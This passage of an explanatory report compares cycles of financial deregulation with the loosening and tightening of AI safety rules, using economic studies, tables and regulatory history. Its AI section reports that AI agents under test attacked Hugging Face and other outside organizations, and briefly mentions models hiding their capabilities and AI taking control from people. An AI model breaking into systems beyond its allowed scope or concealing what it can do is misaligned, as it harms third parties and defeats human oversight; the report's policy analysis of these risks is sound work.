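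Household debt is a more current worry. In 2025 Canadian households owed about $1.75 for every dollar of disposable income. Most Canadian mortgages fix the interest rate for five years or less, so a lasting rise in rates reaches borrowers much sooner than in the United States, where 30-year fixed rates are common. Mortgage insurance would protect the banks from losses on many defaults, but it would not keep households from cutting their spending or the government from bearing those losses.

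Canada's long calm is some evidence that it is safer than average. At Danielsson and colleagues' typical rate of one crisis every 37 years, a country would have only a 0.6 percent chance of avoiding a crisis from 1840 to 2026. But people study Canada because it stayed calm, and among 24 countries with the same average risk, the chance that at least one would have such a record is about 14 percent. Starting the count in 1840 also makes Canada's record look better, because its banks had twice stopped converting their notes into coin in the three years before.

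Canada's 186 years without a crisis are weak evidence that its risk of one is close to zero. A country with a 1 percent chance of a crisis each year would have a 15 percent chance of going that long without one. Most of those years also passed before Canadian banks held the mortgages they hold today or owned securities dealers.

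## How general the pattern is across countries

Canada and the United States alone are too few to show which outcome is more common when governments loosen bank rules. Economists have therefore studied larger sets of cases, and their findings depend on whether they chose the cases by looking for crises or for changes in the rules.

### Ten booms and busts

Jihad Dagher's *Regulatory Cycles: Revisiting the Political Economy of Financial Crises* (2018), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, chooses its cases from past financial crises. Most come from Charles Kindleberger and Robert Aliber's list of the ten biggest financial bubbles. The paper covers England in 1720 and 1825, the American crashes of 1929, 2000 and 2008, the crises of the 1990s in Japan, Sweden and South Korea, and the Irish and Spanish housing busts of 2008. Dagher also worked on the model in which politicians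 loosen rules to look competent.

For each case, Dagher read the existing histories and judged the government's stance from its laws, enforcement and supervision. He called a policy procyclical if it helped credit and asset prices rise in the boom or restricted credit in the bust, whether or not it was a good policy. This approach let him count the erosion of regulation as well as its repeal, but it left a lot to his judgment. Staff numbers and budgets offered only a rough check. Japan's finance ministry lost staff during the country's boom, as he expected. Ireland's central bank spent more on staff throughout the Irish boom, even though the government was openly promoting "light-touch" regulation.

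In almost every case, the boom followed a period of deregulation. The deregulation intensified within five years of the crisis in every case except Spain, which The New Republic reported as nine cases out of ten. Incumbents lost power after every crash but one, apparently the dot-com crash of 2000, which hurt shareholders but left the banks unscathed. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, in office since 1955, lost power in 1993, and Ireland's Fianna Fáil suffered a historic defeat in 2011.

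The turnover shows that voters punish governments for crashes, but not that they want stricter rules. Dagher notes that European voters threw out governments during the Depression regardless of the governments' economic ideology.

Sweden fits Dagher's account least. It abolished liquidity requirements for banks in 1983 and ceilings on lending and interest rates in 1985. Office prices in Stockholm quadrupled between 1980 and 1990, and loan losses at the major banks eventually reached about 12 percent of a year's GDP. But Dagher found little evidence that private interests had dictated the reforms, that supervision had deteriorated or that the government had sponsored risky lending as other governments did. Sweden was also defending a fixed exchange rate, and the high interest rates this required helped end the boom. Afterward, Sweden tightened oversight but kept liberalizing.

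Dagher suggests that strong institutions and low corruption may guard against procyclical regulation, but Sweden had both and still had a crisis. That crisis is hard to explain by lobbying and corruption, though it is consistent with the simpler claim that loosening regulation can lead to a crash.

### The Bubble Act, 1720 to 1825

The South Sea Company began in 1711 as a South American trading venture, but it traded little and mostly handled government debt. In 1720 it bid to convert the rest of the national debt into its own shares, and bribed politicians to approve the plan. Its share price rose from £120 in January to about £550 in early June. Promoters were also selling shares in many new companies, some of them ludicrous, and the South Sea Company wanted to eliminate these competitors.

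That June, at the South Sea Company's request, Parliament passed the Bubble Act, which required new joint-stock companies (those with tradable shares) to get parliamentary approval. When the Attorney General prosecuted three companies, investors panicked and sold South Sea shares too. By September the South Sea Company's bank had failed, and Parliament later expelled the Chancellor of the Exchequer. The episode is a poor example of deregulation before a crash, since the main new law was a restriction, which Parliament passed before the crash and kept afterwards.

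The repeal of the Bubble Act looks more like the usual pattern. From 1822 British investors rushed into mining companies and the bonds of newly independent Latin American states. Gregor MacGregor, a Scottish adventurer, raised a £600,000 loan for Poyais, a country he had made up. In March 1825 some legislators called for stricter enforcement of the Bubble Act, but members of Parliament with stakes in the new companies opposed this, and Parliament repealed the act in June. A full panic followed late that year. By the end of 1826, nearly 10 percent of English banks had failed.

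The repeal can't have caused a boom that had started three years earlier, and bond prices were already slipping before the act was repealed. Historians disagree about whether the act still restrained anyone by then. Some think it had slowed the industrial revolution by making it harder for firms to raise capital, which would make the repeal sensible but badly timed. Parliament responded to the panic partly by loosening another rule. In 1826 it allowed banks with more than six partners to open at least 65 miles from London, because larger banks could raise more capital and better withstand runs.

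### Why a list of crises can mislead

Dagher's list, like Barr's three episodes, leaves out cases in which governments loosened rules and no crisis followed. Suppose 10 out of 100 country-decades (ten-year periods in one country) contain a crisis, and nine of those ten crises followed deregulation. The risk of a crisis after deregulation still depends on how many of the 90 calm decades also followed deregulation.

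| Decades with deregulation | Risk of crisis with deregulation | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 in 50, or 18% | 1 in 50, or 2% |
| 85 | 9 in 85, or 10.6% | 1 in 15, or 6.7% |
| 90 | 9 in 90, or 10% | 1 in 10, or 10% |

Suppose ten out of 100 decades included a financial crisis, and nine of those ten also included deregulation. If 50 of the 100 decades included deregulation, a crisis was nine times as likely in those decades as in the others. If 85 did, a crisis was about 1.6 times as likely, and if 90 did, it was equally likely with or without deregulation. Someone who studied only the ten crises couldn't tell which case was true, because nine of the ten would include deregulation in all three.

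*Regulation, financial crises, and liberalization traps* (Marchionne, Pisicoli and Fratianni, 2021) cites a well-known finding by Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart that liberalization came before about 70 percent of the banking crises in their sample. This figure has the same weakness, because it is the share of crises that followed liberalization, not the share of liberalizations that ended in a crisis. Deregulation spread through industrial countries in the 1980s and developing countries in the 1990s, and many calm years must therefore have followed it too.

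### Starting from the rules instead

Baron and Green, in *The Aftermath of Credit Booms*, avoid this problem by starting with governments that removed credit ceilings, the limits on bank loan growth that many countries had imposed after the Second World War to control inflation. The study covered 13 advanced and emerging economies between 1971 and 1990, according to *The Role Banking Deregulation Plays in Economic Booms and Busts* (2026), a summary from Green's university, SDSU. Lending in the affected categories grew by nearly 30 percent within three years. Growth later reversed, and 11 of the 13 countries had a banking crisis.

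The economists compared types of loan that the ceilings had affected differently, and the comparison is good evidence that removing the ceilings caused the lending boom. The link to the crises is less certain, because a banking crisis affects a whole economy and these countries faced many of the same shocks in the 1970s and 1980s. Five governments tried to restore the ceilings, and all five had a crisis within five years. They may have acted too late, or only because trouble was already visible.

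In *Financial Liberalizations, Booms, and Crashes*, Grimm, Schularick and Verner (2026) also include the calm years. They answered 21 yes-or-no questions about bank rules in 18 advanced economies for every year from the 1940s to 2020. Nine concern rules that directly restrict the supply of credit, such as caps on lending rates or barriers to new banks. They then estimated what happened after a country loosened a rule, compared with what would have happened without the change.

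Loosening one of the nine credit rules raised inflation-adjusted lending by about 3.5 percent over the next five years. GDP per person was 0.7 percent higher after three years but had returned to its earlier path by the eighth. The chance of a banking crisis was 2.8 percentage points higher after three years and 9.8 points higher after eight. Crises began in 1.9 percent of country-years, which implies a risk of about 14 percent over eight years, so one loosening would raise that risk to roughly 24 percent.

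Loosening the other 12 rules, which include the separation of commercial and investment banking, had little effect on growth or crises. This gives some support to those who doubt that repealing Glass-Steagall did much harm, although the 12 rules were tested as a group.

Governments might loosen rules because they expect faster growth, so Grimm and colleagues also looked for rule changes made for unrelated reasons. In June 1958, for example, Germany's constitutional court struck down a rule that new pharmacies had to prove they were needed. A month later, another court applied the same reasoning to bank branches. They found 17 changes of this kind, 13 of them loosenings, and estimated that such a loosening raised lending by about 8.5 percent over five years. This strengthens the case that deregulation causes credit to grow. The idea that this growth then leads to a crisis fits Baron and Xiong's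 evidence on credit booms, but 17 events are too few to test it well.

Grimm and colleagues also asked whether the boom was worth the added risk. The answer depends on risk aversion, which economists measure with a number that is higher when people give more weight to bad outcomes. Loosening a credit rule was worthwhile for any value below 7.2. Experiments and most models of the whole economy suggest a value between 1 and 3, though economists often use higher values in models of share prices. At a value of 1, the loosening was worth about 0.3 percent of consumption a year. Deregulation can therefore make a crisis more likely and still be a reasonable choice. But the calculation treats a country as one average person, so it leaves out how unevenly the losses from a crisis are spread.

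Mahmood, at the National University of Singapore, found a similar sequence using an index of American bank regulation built from newspapers published between 1926 and 2023. Bank share returns and lending rose soon after deregulation, and crises became more likely later. The pattern also appeared in five other English-speaking countries.

Marchionne and colleagues compared 138 countries from 1996 to 2017 and found that the risk of a crisis was highest at middling levels of regulation, which conflicts with the idea that stricter rules are always safer. They argue that banks in a newly liberalized system have few ways to diversify, so they concentrate on a small number of risky assets. The study measured regulation with the Heritage Foundation's financial freedom index, a single score for each country, so it can't show which rules matter. It does suggest that a country may be in most danger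 partway through deregulation.

### Bank branching in the United States

US states relaxed their limits on bank branches over several decades, and the Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 allowed banks to open branches across state lines. Dagher, who criticizes much other deregulation, says economists agree that this act was good because it let banks spread their risks.

Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan found in their 1996 paper, *The Finance-Growth Nexus*, that income and output per person grew faster after a state allowed more branching. They attributed this to better lending rather than more lending, which may explain why the results differed from those of lifting credit ceilings. Grimm and colleagues find a similar difference across countries. After governments loosened rules on entry and competition, including branching limits, credit and GDP rose gradually and stayed higher. The boom and bust appeared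 most clearly after governments removed limits on the price or quantity of loans. These estimates are less precise than those for all nine credit rules together.

In *What Drives Deregulation?* (1999), Randall Kroszner and Strahan found that states acted sooner where small banks, which the limits protected, were weaker, and where small firms that relied on bank loans were more important. New technology, such as cash machines, had also made local monopolies less valuable. States therefore seem to have changed their laws because the balance between interest groups shifted, an explanation that does not require anyone to have forgotten a past crisis.

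Branching and the related reforms may also have made local economies less stable. Mian, Sufi and Verner (2017), in *How do credit supply shocks affect the real economy?*, found that states that had deregulated earlier, such as Connecticut, had a larger boom and then a deeper bust in the American business cycle from 1982 to 1992. Equitable Growth's *Are economic boom-and-bust cycles stronger when capital is more available?* explains that wages and local prices had risen more in those states, so firms laid off more workers in the downturn and found it harder to compete. This is consistent with the finding on growth, because a state can grow faster on average and still have larger swings.

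### The cases compared

| Case | Calm beforehand | Calm or distress | Reason given | Who pressed for it | What followed | Evidence of a causal link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US thrifts, 1980–82 | About 45 years | Distress | Let thrifts earn more | Congress and regulators | Cleanup cost about $160bn | Strong, but delay also raised the cost |
| US branching, 1970s–1994 | Varied | Both | Competition, diversification | Large banks, small borrowers | Faster growth, larger local swings | Fairly strong |
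| Sweden, 1983–85 | About 40 years | Calm banks, strained public finances | Controls no longer worked | Finance minister, opposition parties | Crisis in the early 1990s | Fairly strong, but the currency peg mattered |
| Japan, 1980s | Over 30 years | Calm banks, strained public finances | Wider markets for government debt | Banks, securities firms, US government | Crisis in the 1990s | Disputed, since low interest rates also fed the boom |
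| Canada, 1987 | Two years after small failures | Recovery | Competition | Federal and Ontario governments | No crisis in 2008 | No harm to explain |
| Glass-Steagall, 1987–99 | None in 1987, about five years in 1999 | Both | Banks were losing business | Large banks | Crisis of 2008 | Heavily disputed |
| US derivatives, 2000 | About six years | Calm | Legal certainty | Dealers, Treasury, Federal Reserve | AIG rescue in 2008 | Disputed |
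| US mortgage pre-emption, 2004 | About ten years | Calm | Uniform national rules | Comptroller, national banks | Larger local booms and busts | Strong |
| US midsize banks, 2018–19 | About eight years | Calm | Rules too heavy for their size | Regional banks | Silicon Valley Bank failed | Disputed |
| US capital rules, 2025–26 | Two years after the 2023 failures | Calm | Requirements too high for the risks | Largest banks | Too early to tell | None yet |

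The evidence is best where economists could compare places under different rules at the same time. In *Credit-induced boom and bust*, Di Maggio and Kermani estimate that the 2004 pre-emption of state lending laws raised annual lending by 11 percent from 2004 to 2006, an increase associated with a 3.3 percent rise in annual house price growth. The repeal of Glass-Steagall applied to the whole country at once, so economists can't make a similar comparison for it.

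The length of a calm period is a poor predictor of when governments will loosen financial rules. They have done so after as little as two years of calm and after more than 40, and some acted because of trouble. South Korea loosened its rules in 1993 and 1994, after economic growth had slowed. It also turned 24 weak finance companies into merchant banks, most of which took on risky new business, much as insolvent American thrifts had done.

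Competition was a more common factor than financial stability. In many of these cases, banks or thrifts were losing business to rivals with fewer restrictions, such as money market funds, securities firms or foreign banks, and the old rule had often become hard to defend. Governments differed more in how they handled supervision. Canada strengthened supervision in the same year it widened banks' powers. In 1984, Japan dissolved the finance ministry division that regulated financial institutions, and its supervisors could audit a bank only once every two or three years. Sweden had a crisis without a comparable decline in supervision, so adequate supervision may reduce the danger without removing it.

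### Ratchet or cycle

Grimm and colleagues count 279 loosenings and only 107 tightenings across their 18 countries. They record whether a rule exists, not how strict it is, so the count misses much of the increase in capital requirements after 2008 and may make deregulation look more one-sided than it was. Their data also include tightening without a crisis. Many countries imposed new limits on credit and interest rates in the first decades after the war, though none of the 18 had a systemic banking crisis between the war and 1974.

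Countries have mostly loosened their limits on lending and interest rates since the 1970s. Britain is a partial exception. It abolished its credit controls in 1971, had a property boom and a banking crisis, and brought back interest rate ceilings in late 1973, but it deregulated again under Margaret Thatcher. By the decade before 2008, all 18 countries had similar, much looser rules.

Supervision has been more cyclical. According to Dagher, the number of staff at American financial regulators jumped in the late 1980s and early 1990s, fell back by the mid-2000s and rose again after 2008. Part of the first jump was hiring to deal with failed banks. After their crises, Japan and Sweden liberalized further while supervising banks more closely. The United States did something similar after 2008, when Congress tightened capital rules and stress tests but did not restore the old barriers between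 commercial and investment banks. Even capital rules and supervision do not always become tighter after a crisis, since American regulators began easing both within about two years of the bank failures of 2023.

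## Whether AI safety rules face the same loosening

The financial cases suggest how rules for artificial intelligence (AI) could weaken. Governments or companies adopt safety rules, the rules work, and serious harm stays rare. People then take the lack of harm as proof that the danger was exaggerated, and they loosen the rules. This is a forecast, because no country has yet had a long period of little harm under binding AI safety rules. The European Union's first bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025, and California's law on frontier models (the most capable ones) took effect in January 2026. But governments and companies have already dropped or delayed some safeguards, and their stated reasons show whether any of them are citing a lack of harm yet.

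### Who has compared AI with finance

Paech, a professor of financial law at the London School of Economics, makes the most direct comparison. His *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* (2026) describes the mood among governments as "tighten, then loosen" and calls it a "rerun" of financial regulation. He bases this on an OECD working paper. *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, by Paech and Cohen, draws three parallels with the 2008 crisis: firms know more than their supervisors, rules adapt too slowly, and countries struggle to coordinate.

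Paech objects that governments are simplifying AI rules "before the rules have even been tested", so unlike the regulators in the hypothesis, they can't be relying on a record of success. He also thinks AI is harder to regulate than finance. After 2008 financial supervisors could at least agree on stability as a goal, whereas governments disagree about how to balance privacy, competition, free expression and innovation.

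Other comparisons with finance are about markets. An article in Tech Policy Press likens the American deregulation of technology to the deregulation before 2008, and Wray's *Minsky's Vision and the Coming AI-Induced Crash* applies Minsky's ideas to a crash caused by AI. Investors could lose a lot of money on AI companies whose models are safe, so these warnings are little help in judging whether safety rules will last.

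### The reasons given for loosening

| Date | Change | Reason given | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | EU drops proposed AI liability rules | Less red tape, more competition | Cost, competition |
| 2025–26 | US administration resists binding rules | Compliance burdens, keeping America's lead | Cost, competition |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Rivals "blazing ahead", an "anti-regulatory political climate" | Competition, politics |
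| July 2026 | EU delays duties for high-risk AI | Late standards, unready authorities | Practical readiness |

None of these reasons is that AI has a clean safety record. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came closest to arguing the opposite. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in 2023, committed it to introduce stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and to pause if it couldn't. For example, a model that could help someone make biological weapons would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. The third version, published on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge to pause.

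In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed "an anti-regulatory political climate", requirements that one company could hardly meet alone, and ambiguous evidence. Its models passed most quick tests of biology knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer studies finished. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

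Anthropic's change to its safety policy resembles the savings and loan case more than deregulation after a long calm. The Bank Board cut capital requirements when thrifts were about to fall below them, and Anthropic dropped its pledge as its models approached the thresholds that could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund add in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold.

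Williams and Freund also point out that the pledge was weaker than it looked, because an escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. Under the new policy, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. But it moved some tougher measures, such as security against theft by foreign governments, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund prefer the new policy to a promise the company would not keep, though they worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will use it as an excuse to weaken theirs.

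Anthropic also set itself public goals that it is not bound to meet. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished one of them, an automated way to find weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months early. That is some evidence that nonbinding goals can work, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Lawmakers postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), lawmakers cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The law that postponed the duties also added new bans and stronger enforcement tools.

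A company can't follow standards that nobody has written, so there was a good case for waiting. But a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, so the delay leaves more systems outside the rules.

The EU's earlier decision on liability was more clearly about cost. Tech Brew (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital policy chief, said the aim was to cut red tape and boost competition. She denied that the EU was giving in to JD Vance, the American vice president, who had attacked "onerous" technology regulation at a summit in Paris days before.

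American officials have come closer to saying that the danger was exaggerated. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, dismissed those who warned about it as a "doomer industrial complex". Trump does not share fears of losing control of AI and says nobody can slow its development, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. These officials doubted the danger before AI safety rules had any record of working, so a long calm can't have caused their doubts. The federal government has also moved to pre-empt state AI laws, much as the Comptroller of the Currency did with state mortgage laws in 2004.

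### Tightening after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked a real company, Hugging Face. Anthropic's models also broke into outside organizations during tests. The incidents strengthened calls for caution, including from people who ran the companies.

On November 30 Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one from November to January. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no incident had prompted the decision. He might extend the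 delay if he is not satisfied by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

Anthropic therefore paused nine months after dropping its promise to pause. Its written policy was a poor guide to what it would do, and competition did not prevent a six-week delay in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, jumped on the news. One jump in a share price is weak evidence that investors accept pauses, and a company that pauses voluntarily can resume without anyone else's approval.

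State laws are harder to undo. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Tam, in *United States*, writes that New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

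Disclosure duties may not show whether AI is safe, because a company could comply with them and still release a dangerous model. The laws' effects also depend heavily on how officials apply them. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Officials could erode the law without a vote to repeal it by interpreting a vague duty weakly, as the Federal Reserve eroded Glass-Steagall through its reading of "engaged principally".

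The federal government tightened its oversight without adopting binding rules. Officials approved OpenAI's and Anthropic's most powerful models before wide release, a step that Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) calls "unthinkable just months ago". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes a growing number of officials taking the risks seriously as models became more capable. An approval process that depends on officials' attitudes can easily end if those attitudes change.

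On September 29 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it morally binding. That day Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

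Congress had passed none of the stronger proposals by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Only one has support from both parties. Most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it passed, so at the current pace they would first apply to models that do not exist yet.

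European officials have also become more active. The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Events so far in 2026 fit the part of the regulatory cycle when trouble leads to tighter regulation, but they don't yet show whether regulation loosens once the trouble stops.

### Lobbying and capture

AI companies have the advantages that helped banks before 2008, and their information advantage may be larger than the banks' was. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* argues that the gap in understanding between firms and regulators is wider in AI than in finance and will probably grow.

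For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (steering which problems get attention), 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, 10 mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would leave regulation absent, weak or too focused on some goals at the expense of others. The interviews show how experts think influence works, but not how much it changes policy. There is no AI equivalent yet of Igan and colleagues' study of mortgage lenders.

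Companies' positions on regulation have shifted. The AI Now Institute notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", and that within 15 months the company was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision. A company can favour regulation and still oppose a particular rule, but one that opposes every concrete proposal gives regulation little support. The newsletter article *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* claims that no major federal proposal backed by the industry has included enforceable safety testing or independent audits.

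That claim does not fit every company now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation, including mandatory testing and a power to block the release and training of dangerous models. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which would solve the problem the company cited in February. The proposal could be sincere and still serve Anthropic's interests, especially if smaller rivals found the tests harder to afford.

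Donors are funding both sides of the political fight over AI regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Hashim and colleagues expect spending in the 2028 election to far exceed that of the 2026 midterms.

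The public also follows AI more closely than it followed derivatives in 1998, when Rubin saw no way to mobilize it. A poll for Hashim and colleagues' publication found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown in AI. But WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) lists jobs, electricity bills and children's safety as the main AI issues in the campaign. Voters who care about those issues may not notice if Congress weakens a rule on testing frontier models.

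### How little a few calm years prove

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is the same every year, p. The chance of n years in a row without one is then (1 − p)^n. The highest annual risk still reasonably compatible with such a record is the p that makes this chance 5 percent. When n is large, this p is about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

| Calm years | Shortcut (3/n) | Exact upper bound on annual risk |
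|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

Three calm years therefore can't rule out even a very high annual risk. They also don't show that the risk is high, because the bound would be the same if the true risk were zero. It would take about 300 calm years to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk was below 1 percent a year. With the numbers from the earlier example, even the forgetful observer would lower the probability of danger only from 50 to 46 percent after three calm years.

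Counting individual uses of AI instead of years makes the safety record look more impressive, but it doesn't necessarily show that the yearly risk is low. A million uses without a disaster put the upper bound on the chance of disaster at 3 in a million per use. If people use the system a billion times a year, that bound still allows up to 3,000 disasters a year.

Both calculations assume that the danger stays the same, which is a poor assumption for AI. Suppose a company replaces its main model every four months. After three years it has released nine models and replaced eight of them, so its clean record comes mostly from the replaced models. If all nine were equally risky, the upper bound on the risk from the next one would still be 28 percent. If the next one is much more capable, the record is even weaker evidence of its safety. A bank's risk can also grow in calm years, as Minsky argued,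 but that happens because bankers borrow more, whereas AI models become more capable even if nobody relaxes a rule.

Near misses are more informative than the absence of a catastrophe. Officials learned something about how AI agents behave from the July attack that they could not have learned from any number of months without an incident.

### Whether a failure would restore the rules

Governments survive financial crises and usually write new rules afterwards. If a country drops a good banking rule and the annual risk of a crisis rises from 1 to 5 percent, the chance of a crisis within 20 years rises from 18 to 64 percent. After a crisis, the country can restore the rule and lower the risk again. An AI failure that killed most people or permanently took control away from them would leave no one able to restore the rules, so even a temporary loosening could do permanent harm.

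How much this matters depends on whether smaller failures come first. In 2017 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for advanced AI, no event after which everyone would know it was time to act. The alternative view is that capabilities improve gradually, so people will see smaller failures and respond to them. The incidents of 2026 support the second view so far, since Anthropic, the White House and several members of Congress all moved toward caution within months.

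But early failures help only if they resemble the later ones. In Malmendier and Nagel's study, investors who had lost money on bonds became wary of bonds in particular. Officials who have seen AI agents break into computers may guard against hacking and pay less attention to biological weapons, or to a model that hides what it can do. Their response has also been mostly voluntary, so it could fade before the next failure.

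### When loosening would be right

Some early AI rules are probably badly targeted, and officials who loosen them may be acting on what they have learned. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have covered only models that used more than 10^26 calculations in training and cost over $100 million. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security projected that the cost of such a training run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, so the bill would no longer have covered a model of that size. Keeping that threshold just to be strict would have made little sense.

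Rules that rely on a single test before release may have a similar flaw. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that regulators can't foresee every use of a system, or what it might do with tools invented after they certified it. It recommends evaluating systems continuously, much as governments keep overseeing doctors after licensing them. A regulator who replaced some early tests with good monitoring might appear to be deregulating while making people safer. Monitoring after release would not be enough, though, because the attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents.

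Some critics think the alarm was excessive. Techdirt's *2024* blames "AI panic" for the backlash against it and says a few billionaires paid for much of the campaign to raise the alarm. The source of the money does not show whether the warnings were wrong, just as it does not show whether industry lobbyists' arguments are wrong. A more serious problem is that repeated warnings of disasters that never come can make people ignore a later warning, even when precautions prevented those disasters.

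Another article in Tech Policy Press described the change of tone at the 2025 Paris summit as a "refocus" on genuine risks, not the end of regulation. That reading was reasonable at the time, but it is harder to accept now if refocusing means paying less attention to AI systems that act outside their developers' control, because such systems have since broken into real companies. Tests of the models now in use, or a safeguard that has made a rule on such systems unnecessary, would be better evidence for relaxing the rule than a few years in which nothing terrible happened.

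## Designing AI safety rules that survive long quiet periods

Financial rules weaken in quiet periods because people forget the danger, firms lobby against the rules, and markets outgrow them. Legislators have tried several devices to make rules last, some of which now appear in AI laws. Most counter one or two of these pressures but can make another worse. For example, a rule that is hard to repeal is usually also hard to update.

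### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger requires officials to act when a measurement crosses a set line, so they don't have to argue in good times about whether the danger is real. Prompt corrective action, which Congress introduced in 1991, is the main example in American banking. Before then, regulators had more discretion over when to act, and a 1991 GAO review of 72 cases found that they should have used stronger measures in 37. In many of those 37, they knew what was wrong with the bank but had not made it fix the problem.

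The original rules sorted banks into five categories by capital, as described in American Banker's *Upturn Made Plans for Early Intervention Irrelevant*. A bank became undercapitalized when its capital fell below 8 percent of risk-weighted assets or 4 percent of total assets. Regulators imposed restrictions that grew harsher as its capital fell further. If its capital fell below 2 percent, they had 90 days to seize the bank.

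The capital trigger for prompt corrective action seemed to work well while few banks needed it. No bank failed from June 2004 through January 2007, and the next month GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007) reported that regulators had used prompt corrective action appropriately in the cases it reviewed. Four years later, GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted more than 300 failures since the financial crisis began, which cost the insurance fund almost $60 billion. Every bank that underwent prompt corrective action for low capital and then failed caused a loss to the fund. Relative to assets, those losses were about as large as the losses from failed banks that had not gone through the process.

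The main problem was that capital falls late. Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets and $6 million of capital, but borrowers will never repay $9 million of its loans. The bank reports capital of 6 percent of assets, too high to set off the trigger, until it recognizes those losses, and by then it is already insolvent. GAO found that bad loans and a shortage of liquid assets also helped predict failure, and it recommended that regulators consider adding triggers. More than 80 percent of the failed banks had spent time on a regulatory watch list, over a year on average, but regulators often took no enforcement action until the last days before failure. Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital never fell far enough to set off the 1991 trigger.

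GAO's comparison can't show what the crisis would have cost without the trigger. Regulators said the trigger encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly, and a bank that raised capital in time would not appear among the failures.

Regulators designed the countercyclical capital buffer to act earlier. Under Basel III, banks build up extra capital of up to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets during a credit boom and can use it in a slump. The international guide for the buffer's size depends on how far the ratio of credit to GDP has risen above its trend. The guide is zero for a gap of 2 percentage points or less, 1.25 percent for a gap of 6 points, and 2.5 percent for a gap of 10 points or more.

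National regulators don't have to follow the formula when they set the countercyclical capital buffer. The Federal Reserve adopted its version of the buffer in 2016 and had never set it above zero by the end of 2025. In 2019, after almost ten years of economic growth, its board voted 4 to 1 to keep the buffer at zero, with Lael Brainard dissenting. The Bank of England raised its buffer to 1 percent in 2018, cut it to zero when the pandemic began in March 2020 and returned it to 2 percent by July 2023. For a bank with £300 billion of risk-weighted assets, the 2020 cut freed £3 billion of capital to absorb losses or support lending.

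The Bank of England treats a 2 percent buffer as normal when risks are neither high nor low, so its officials need a reason to go lower, whereas American officials need a reason to have any buffer at all. In a calm year, it is hard to persuade a majority of them that one is needed.

In *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles*, McDonnell (2013) feared that officials with discretion over the buffer would give in to the usual optimism and political pressure, so he preferred a fairly automatic rule. But he doubted it would be easy to find a measure that reliably identified a bubble and that banks couldn't game.

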